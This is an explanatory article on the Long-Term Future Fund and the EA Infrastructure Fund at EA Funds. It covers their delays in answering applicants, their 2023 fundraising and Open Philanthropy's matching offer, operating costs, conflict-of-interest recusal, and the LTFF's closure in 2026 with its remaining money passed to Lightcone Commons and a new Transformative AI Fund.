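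EA Funds also posted average scores out of five from its anonymous feedback form: 4.67 for the application process overall, 4.58 for processing time, 4.3 for evaluation time and 4.7 for communication with evaluators. When asked what share of applicants had filled in the form, EA Funds didn't have the number to hand. Many respondents were content, but without that figure readers can't tell how common bad experiences were. EA Funds said the statistics might be incomplete because most bad experiences came from missed emails and misunderstandings, which were hard to count.

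### Targets, forms and staff

The original targets date from June 2021, when the LTFF and the EAIF stopped using fixed application rounds. Jonas Vollmer, posting as Jonas_ (2021), wrote in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* that the funds would aim to evaluate most applications within 21 days and all of them within 42. On its application page, however, EA Funds promised that each fund "will respond with a funding decision within six weeks", and typically in three. By September 2023 the LTFF's promised limit had grown to eight weeks. EA Funds had therefore blurred the distinction Parikh drew for Ivanov between an aim and a promise for about two years.

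Bergal called the promise "real bad" when Carey pointed it out. Zhang later said EA Funds reworded its forms in August and September 2023 and removed the last commitments about a month later, leaving only predictions and aspirations. In the new wording, the funds aimed for two months for all applications and three weeks for most, said they were currently missing their desired speed, and advised people with urgent requests to apply elsewhere as well. But Parikh acknowledged in the Ivanov thread that other parts of the site still listed a usual time of 21 days.

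The other remedy was to add staff, so the LTFF took on guest fund managers and Zhang went nearly full-time. He wanted to clear the backlog and then make particular people responsible for one another's deadlines. He ranked this among the fund's four highest priorities, though not first. Bergal had found that hiring weaker managers added to her work because she had to recheck their evaluations, and the chair's review was already a bottleneck.

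### The return to rounds

Bergal had pushed for rolling applications and still thought they had improved the LTFF's grants, because the fund could reach people whose plans did not fit a timetable. But rolling applications also gave part-time managers a separate deadline for every applicant. She said in the September AMA that the LTFF should go back to rounds if it could not hire full-time staff within a few months. Hepburn wanted rounds too, with donations collected over the same period, so that managers could rank applicants against one another within a known budget. Someone replying from the LTFF's side argued against rounds because many of the fund's most valuable grants needed very quick decisions. They also argued that applications varied so much in difficulty that a round would delay the easy ones and force the fund to reject good ones that needed longer.

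The LTFF changed its approach in December 2024, when Linch, calebp and Habryka (2024) announced a trial grant round in *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*. They hoped the round would give applicants predictable response times and let the fund reset its funding bar. People who applied by 15 February 2025 would hear back by 31 March, and urgent applicants could use a fast track with a substantially higher bar. The fund planned to reply before 1 February to everyone already in its pipeline, but most of the promising applicants would be told that their applications had been moved into the round.

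Under this schedule, someone who applied on the day of the announcement could wait 101 days, and someone who applied at the deadline could wait 44, both longer than the old median of 29. But applicants now had a date by which they could expect to hear back, which Hepburn had asked for. Those who missed the deadline had only an estimate of when the next round would be. When a reader asked, calebp (2025) replied in *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round (closing on Saturday)* that he was not sure but that it would probably be in the next quarter. In the same thread he said that the EAIF, which had kept rolling applications, was replying in "much less than 8 weeks", though he had not checked for a few weeks.

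There seems to be no public count of the applicants who heard back by 31 March, and the merger with CEA soon disrupted the timetable again. Under *EA Funds grantmaking pause runs 1 June–31 July*, an applicant quoted an earlier notice that EA Funds would not process requests submitted after 9 May until at least 1 August, a delay of twelve weeks. The applicant could not tell whether "process" included evaluation or only the checks and payment. EA Funds said evaluation might continue during the pause, but it could not say how likely the applicant was to hear back by mid-August.

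The figures don't show whether waits got shorter after 2023, because the 2024 averages covered different funds and left out the longest waits, and Parikh's 2025 remark was an impression of one fund. In 2026, Watine still listed late replies to applicants among the EAIF's and LTFF's problems. When the LTFF closed, it moved almost all of its applications to Lightcone Commons, where applicants agreed. Lightcone Commons plans a funding round about every three months. The new Transformative AI Fund will make rolling decisions, according to *Closing the LTFF*. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the fund aims to respond "quickly and reliably" but doesn't give a number of days.

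## What donors were told about money, independence and conflicts of interest

On 2 August 2023 Parikh, posting as calebp, told donors that the LTFF could spend $1 million a month well. Going by recent months, he expected donations of $120,000 a month. Open Philanthropy had promised $2 for every $1 that others gave, which would raise this to $360,000 and leave $640,000 of worthwhile projects unfunded each month. New donations would also be matched, so another $213,000 a month would close the gap. The EAIF wanted $800,000 a month and expected $200,000, of which donors would supply $67,000 and the match the rest.

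Parikh's sum left out the limit on the match. Open Philanthropy would pay each fund at most $3.5 million over six months, but the donations he asked for would have needed a match of $4 million. On 29 August Linch and calebp published a new target that kept to the limit and added a share of operating costs:

| LTFF, over six months | 2 August | 29 August |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
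| Operating costs | none | $0.2 million |
| Donations needed | $2.0 million | $2.7 million |
| Match | $4.0 million | $3.5 million |

The managers felt sure they could give $1 million a month to projects above their funding bar, so that figure depended on where they set the bar. Bergal had estimated the LTFF's bar from the state of the whole field after November 2022. For the EAIF, Zhang used the share of past spending that he believed would meet Open Philanthropy's standard, and said he had not checked whether Open Philanthropy agreed.

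Parikh blamed the low donations partly on falling technology shares and cryptocurrencies, and partly on himself, because he had spent little time on donors. He told one reader that EA Funds spent roughly 100 times as long evaluating grants as raising money, and that it should probably raise more.

The appeal raised money quickly. By 13 September the LTFF had about $1.1 million in donations and firm promises, or $3.3 million with the match, and the EAIF had $500,000, or $1.5 million with the match. Zhang wrote that neither fund was still very short of money for the next six months, though both could use more. By 21 December donors had used up the LTFF's match. Doing so required at least $1.75 million in donations, so the fund had gained at least $5.25 million in under five months, about 85% of its target. The EAIF had drawn only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match, and Zhang expected much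 of the rest to go unclaimed when the offer ended in January.

### Giving now or later

A reader, Aaron Bergman, asked in a comment on the August appeal how urgently the funds needed money. Parikh guessed that $100 that day was about as useful to them as $140 in three months, or $350 in six months, after the match had ended. He warned that these were gut impressions that might not hold up.

An increase of 40% every three months compounds to about 284% a year. Tyler Maule, the donor who had proposed paying grants in halves, called the rate implausible and gave it as 160%, which is four times 40% without compounding. The six-month figure mostly reflects the lost match, though it looks more extreme. A matched $100 donation put $300 into the fund, so Parikh was treating $300 immediately as equal to an unmatched $350 six months later, a rate of about 36% a year.

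His two guesses are hard to reconcile. The match would still be running in three months, so $140 given then would put $420 into the fund. If both guesses are taken literally, the fund would need $420 in late November to make up for missing $300 in August, but only $350 in late February, so money would be scarcer in February than in November. That is possible if large donors relieved the shortage around the end of the year and it then returned. More likely, Parikh had not compared the two numbers.

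Maule argued that if money were worth so much more in August, regular donors would bring their gifts forward or take out loans. He wanted to hear from a grantee who would prefer $10,000 right away to $14,000 in three months. Parikh conceded that the rate might be a bit high but did not think it was crazy, because the funds had unusually good applications and unusually little money, and he expected to hear from large donors later in the year.

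Eth replied that no grantee faced the choice Maule described. Extra money allowed the fund to make more grants, not larger ones, so the 40% compared the next grant it could afford in August with the next one it could afford in November. This is probably what Parikh meant, but it doesn't answer Maule's point that the LTFF could reasonably borrow $300,000 if it expected $3 million to $6 million by the end of the year. Maule offered to donate to the LTFF at once if EA Funds would pay 120% of the sum to its Animal Welfare Fund in December. This was in effect a three-month loan at 20%, half the rate the money was worth on Parikh's numbers. Zhang said he might accept if the LTFF was still badly short on 20 September and nobody had offered better terms.

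Habryka and Zhang agreed with Parikh that early donations were worth more than later ones. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, including the match, would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker, partly because many SERI MATS participants needed money to continue their research. He was unsure about the value of anything beyond $2 million. Zhang said that without a public appeal he would probably have preferred $10,000 immediately to $20,000 in December, but that the appeal made the rate impossible to estimate. The September totals supported Zhang's point. The worst of the shortage was over within two weeks, so Parikh's rate can have applied only to people who gave almost immediately.

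### What the match was worth

Michael St Jules, another commenter, asked what Open Philanthropy would do with the matching money if nobody claimed it. Parikh said he had been talking only about what was useful to the two funds and did not have a great sense of the alternatives. He took Open Philanthropy's past grants and its offer to match as some evidence that it valued the funds' work more than those alternatives. St Jules doubted this, since Open Philanthropy had recently raised its own bar for grants and might be making a last large gift before withdrawing.

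Claire Zabel, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for growing the longtermist and effective altruist communities, had already answered part of the question in Parikh's announcement. She wrote that the money would otherwise probably go to other longtermist grants, and that donors should not read the match as a strong endorsement. Donors were therefore moving Open Philanthropy's money from one use to another. Zhang calculated that if a donor thinks a dollar at Open Philanthropy does 90% as much good as one at the LTFF, each dollar they give does as much good as $1.20 given to the LTFF without a match, because the two matching dollars add only ten cents of value each. If the donor thinks it does 10% as much good, the figure is $2.80.

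LTFF donors used up the $3.5 million available in matching funds, so a $100 donation in August in effect added only $100 to the fund's six-month total, assuming that later donors would have given anyway and claimed the same match. The August donation still got the money to the fund sooner. At the EAIF, most of the match was unclaimed in late December, so a $100 donation there probably did bring in $200 more.

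### Operating costs

Zach Stein-Perlman asked who would pay for operations now that Open Philanthropy was withdrawing. Parikh said he didn't know yet, but he might raise the money separately, charge each fund, or ask a few private donors. He added that much of the $700,000 in annual operating costs varied with the number of grants and would fall if the funds gave away less.

Vincent van der Holst compared that $700,000 with expected donations of $2.4 million, which would make the overhead 29%. Parikh pointed out that the cost covered all four funds, and that they gave away much more than they received from the public. It was 2% of the $35 million that EA Funds paid out in 2022. Nearly all of the cost came from the LTFF and the EAIF, and it was still less than 3% of the $25 million those two funds paid out. Van der Holst accepted the correction.

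Between 60 and 80% of the budget went to Effective Ventures for payments, legal work and technology. Zhang expected costs to rise to about $800,000 a year and proposed that donors to the LTFF and the EAIF each cover half. Under this proposal, 94 to 97% of a donation would reach grantees, rather than 100%. He also disclosed that his job at EA Funds depended partly on this budget.

Overhead was low partly because many fund managers were unpaid, including those who also worked at Open Philanthropy. Paid full-time staff would have cost more but might have answered applications sooner.

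### The separation from Open Philanthropy

Parikh's August announcement disclosed close ties between the two organisations. Bergal had become chair of the LTFF in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy two months later. Daniel had chaired the EAIF since mid-2021 and joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Zabel supervised both there. She also sat on the board of Effective Ventures' British charity, and in that role met Parikh regularly to hear about EA Funds and advise him on everything from daily problems to strategy.

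He qualified this by saying that most of the LTFF's money came from elsewhere, that Open Philanthropy's grants had few conditions, and that as an organisation it saw little of what the funds did, although Bergal and Daniel saw a great deal. But he also recalled several conversations with fund managers who wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either he or its own grantmaker thought necessary, so Open Philanthropy could influence the funds without asking for anything.

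The two organisations wanted EA Funds to be visibly independent after the FTX Future Fund, another large funder, shut down. Open Philanthropy's staff had proposed the first steps. Both chairs would leave their posts, Parikh would report to a different board member, and the match would replace fixed grants.

The separation from Open Philanthropy was only partial. Parikh said EA Funds was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy, but added in a footnote that this was not a strong commitment. When Jeroen Willems praised the end of all staff overlap, Eth corrected him, saying that an Open Philanthropy employee could still be a fund manager. The match also left the LTFF heavily reliant on Open Philanthropy for the time being. Open Philanthropy provided two-thirds of the total from each matched gift, compared with 40% of the fund's money in 2022, although other donors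 now decided how much it paid.

In the AMA hosted by Linch and colleagues, an anonymous questioner asked why Open Philanthropy didn't simply fund the LTFF's best unfunded projects, given that the LTFF's chair worked there. Parikh replied that the shared chair had "helped less than one might naively think". He had the impression that Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating applications that the LTFF liked but couldn't afford. He was working on a way to share them so that Open Philanthropy could look at some without having to check them all.

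Bergal, speaking for herself, estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's stronger applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had no open call for technical AI safety projects and only one person working full-time on such grants, so she advised against concluding that it had judged a project to be weak. Parikh's and Bergal's answers suggest that the shared chairs did more to make the funds look dependent than to help applicants.

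However, Open Philanthropy's money had affected some of the LTFF's choices. Zhang said Open Philanthropy had not wanted to support an organisation both directly and through the LTFF, so the fund had done less to evaluate organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported. He hoped the match would remove the problem.

Other donors had less influence. Zhang wrote that the managers often did not know who the donors were or what they wanted, so they served donors poorly, but nobody could press the managers for favours. He was wary of taking money from AI companies. A commenter called sapphire said they would have given $300,000 to $400,000 if they had not worried that AI safety money was really advancing AI capabilities. Sapphire pointed to ties between people named in the appeal and the AI company Anthropic.

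### Personal ties and recusal

Parikh said little in public about grantmakers' ties to applicants. His most direct answers are two comments from May 2022 under Zhang's post *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (Linch, 2022). Zhang argued that conflicts of interest are unavoidable in such a small community, since the person who knows an applicant is often also the one who understands the work. He had at first recused himself over even small ties. By the time of the post, he would definitely recuse himself for a romantic partner, very probably for a colleague or housemate, and probably for a close friend. For weaker ties he would disclose the connection and carry on. He also tried to avoid becoming too friendly with grantees.

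A commenter called ofer asked whether this matched EA Funds' policy, and quoted the internal draft that Jonas Vollmer had published that January. Under the draft, a manager who lived with an applicant, or had a romantic, close personal or close working relationship with them, should by default not discuss the grant or vote on it. Colleagues could still ask the manager for information. If recusal left nobody suitable to judge the application, EA Funds would try to pass it to another good grantmaker, but it preferred an evaluation by a manager with a conflict to no evaluation at all.

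Parikh thought Zhang's practice was consistent with the policy. He said that managers often raised doubtful cases with him or a chair, who often advised them to proceed as usual or to join the discussion without voting. If those cases included close friends or colleagues, the practice was looser than the written default, which kept managers out of both the discussion and the vote. Parikh may have been thinking mainly of weaker ties.

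ofer thought longtermist grantmakers were not strict enough. If a project on existential risk could get money only with the vote of the applicant's close friend, ofer would rather leave it unfunded. It is often very hard to tell whether such a project will help or do harm, so a friend's bias could easily decide the matter. The draft policy reflects the opposite judgement, that losing the best-informed person usually costs more than the bias does. Neither side had data, and the funds' lack of systematic checks on past grants meant that none was likely to appear.

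Asked whether EA Funds would publish a finished policy, Parikh said he intended to "at some point" but didn't know when he would have time. There seems to be no sign that he did. *COI policies for grantmakers*, a July 2023 guide, recommends that grantmakers publish such policies, or at least explain them to applicants, so that people can notice violations. Anyone who found Vollmer's comment could read his draft, but it did not require managers to disclose conflicts or recusals in the funds' public reports, so outsiders couldn't check whether anyone followed it. The LTFF had once leaned towards more disclosure. In *Request for Feedback*, Habryka (2020) had asked readers to comment on an earlier draft for the fund, and he argued in the discussion for being slow to recuse but very open about ties.

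The only new disclosure in the September 2023 AMA came from Zhang, who mentioned a small tie to one of the groups working on non-human minds and said he would probably recuse himself if that group applied.

### The closure of the LTFF

The same questions came up again when the managers had to decide what to do with the LTFF's last few million dollars. The EA Forum page *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) lists the closure announcement under Parikh's username and shows that it was posted on 11 August 2026, in the same minute as Lundin's launch post for the new fund.

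In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh gives three reasons for stopping. He believes that part-time grantmakers with other jobs in the field develop better judgement. He thinks that spending billions of dollars well will depend less on hours of evaluation than on noticing important ideas that others have missed. He and his colleagues had also found other work that seemed more valuable to them, such as Habryka's new platform.

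The remaining reason was legal and reputational risk. Many of the grants that excited Parikh most went to individuals or companies, or supported work close to policy and advocacy, and these kinds of grants created the most risk for CEA. He had found himself considering only grants that CEA could comfortably handle. He called this a reasonable trade for CEA but not one he wanted to make. When Parikh and colleagues announced the merger in April 2025, they called EA Funds "a natural fit" for CEA's strategy. Parikh does not blame the merger, and the new fund can still make these kinds of grants. He understood that EA Funds and CEA were working on ways to reduce the friction.

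He also wrote that other funders now ran large programmes in the LTFF's areas. According to an earlier LTFF fundraising post, full replacements were unlikely to appear soon because proposed alternatives often failed quickly or turned out to be narrower. The managers didn't pass on the LTFF's name because Parikh thought the fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement and that a new team should earn its own record.

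About $3.7 million remained. The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and gave the Transformative AI Fund roughly $0.9 million to start with. (One paragraph of the announcement, apparently left over from a draft, has the whole balance going to the new fund first, with LTFF managers controlling three-quarters of it.)

Part of the $2.8 million was to go through the platform that Habryka described in Lightcone Commons. On the platform, evaluators rank projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The first round was to distribute about $20 million. Its funders included Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Moskovitz's fortune is the main source of Open Philanthropy's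 money, and some LTFF managers planned to continue making grants at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

Habryka was one of the LTFF's managers, the founder of the platform receiving its money, and a participant in the round. Lightcone normally charges funders 3% and pays evaluators another 2%. It waived both for the LTFF, which Parikh said would avoid "any perception of conflict of interest". Together, the fees would have been $140,000 on the full $2.8 million.

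A commenter welcomed the waiver but said that administrative fees mattered less than conflicts of interest. In such a small field, the commenter said, many recipients would be friends and former colleagues of the people choosing them, which could bias where the money went. The commenter thought this was inevitable, and acceptable if everyone recognised it. Two days after the announcement, nobody had replied. The objection is sound, and the waiver doesn't address it. Having several evaluators may dilute one person's favouritism, but LTFF managers would still choose which evaluators to trust, and Parikh did not say what recusal rules would apply. He argued for keeping the managers in charge on the grounds that donors had given money because they trusted these particular people.

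Applicants whose requests had moved to Lightcone Commons didn't need to apply again. The LTFF was still considering those requests for its own remaining money and promised an answer either way. With an applicant's permission, it might also pass a promising request to Lundin's team, including one it had rejected.

The new fund usually makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to *Transformative AI Fund*, a page on EA Funds' website. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had relied on the LTFF and one other fund to distribute its donors' money for reducing catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that both funds are closing and treats Lundin's fund as a new organisation. On its donation page for Lundin's fund, *Effective Altruism Funds*, Giving What We Can warns that it has not yet evaluated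 the fund.

As of early December 2026, neither the Transformative AI Fund nor Lightcone Commons seems to have published results showing how the LTFF's money was used. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lundin promised a first quarterly report, including figures on response times, before the end of the year, and asked readers to judge the fund by its reports rather than by the launch post.
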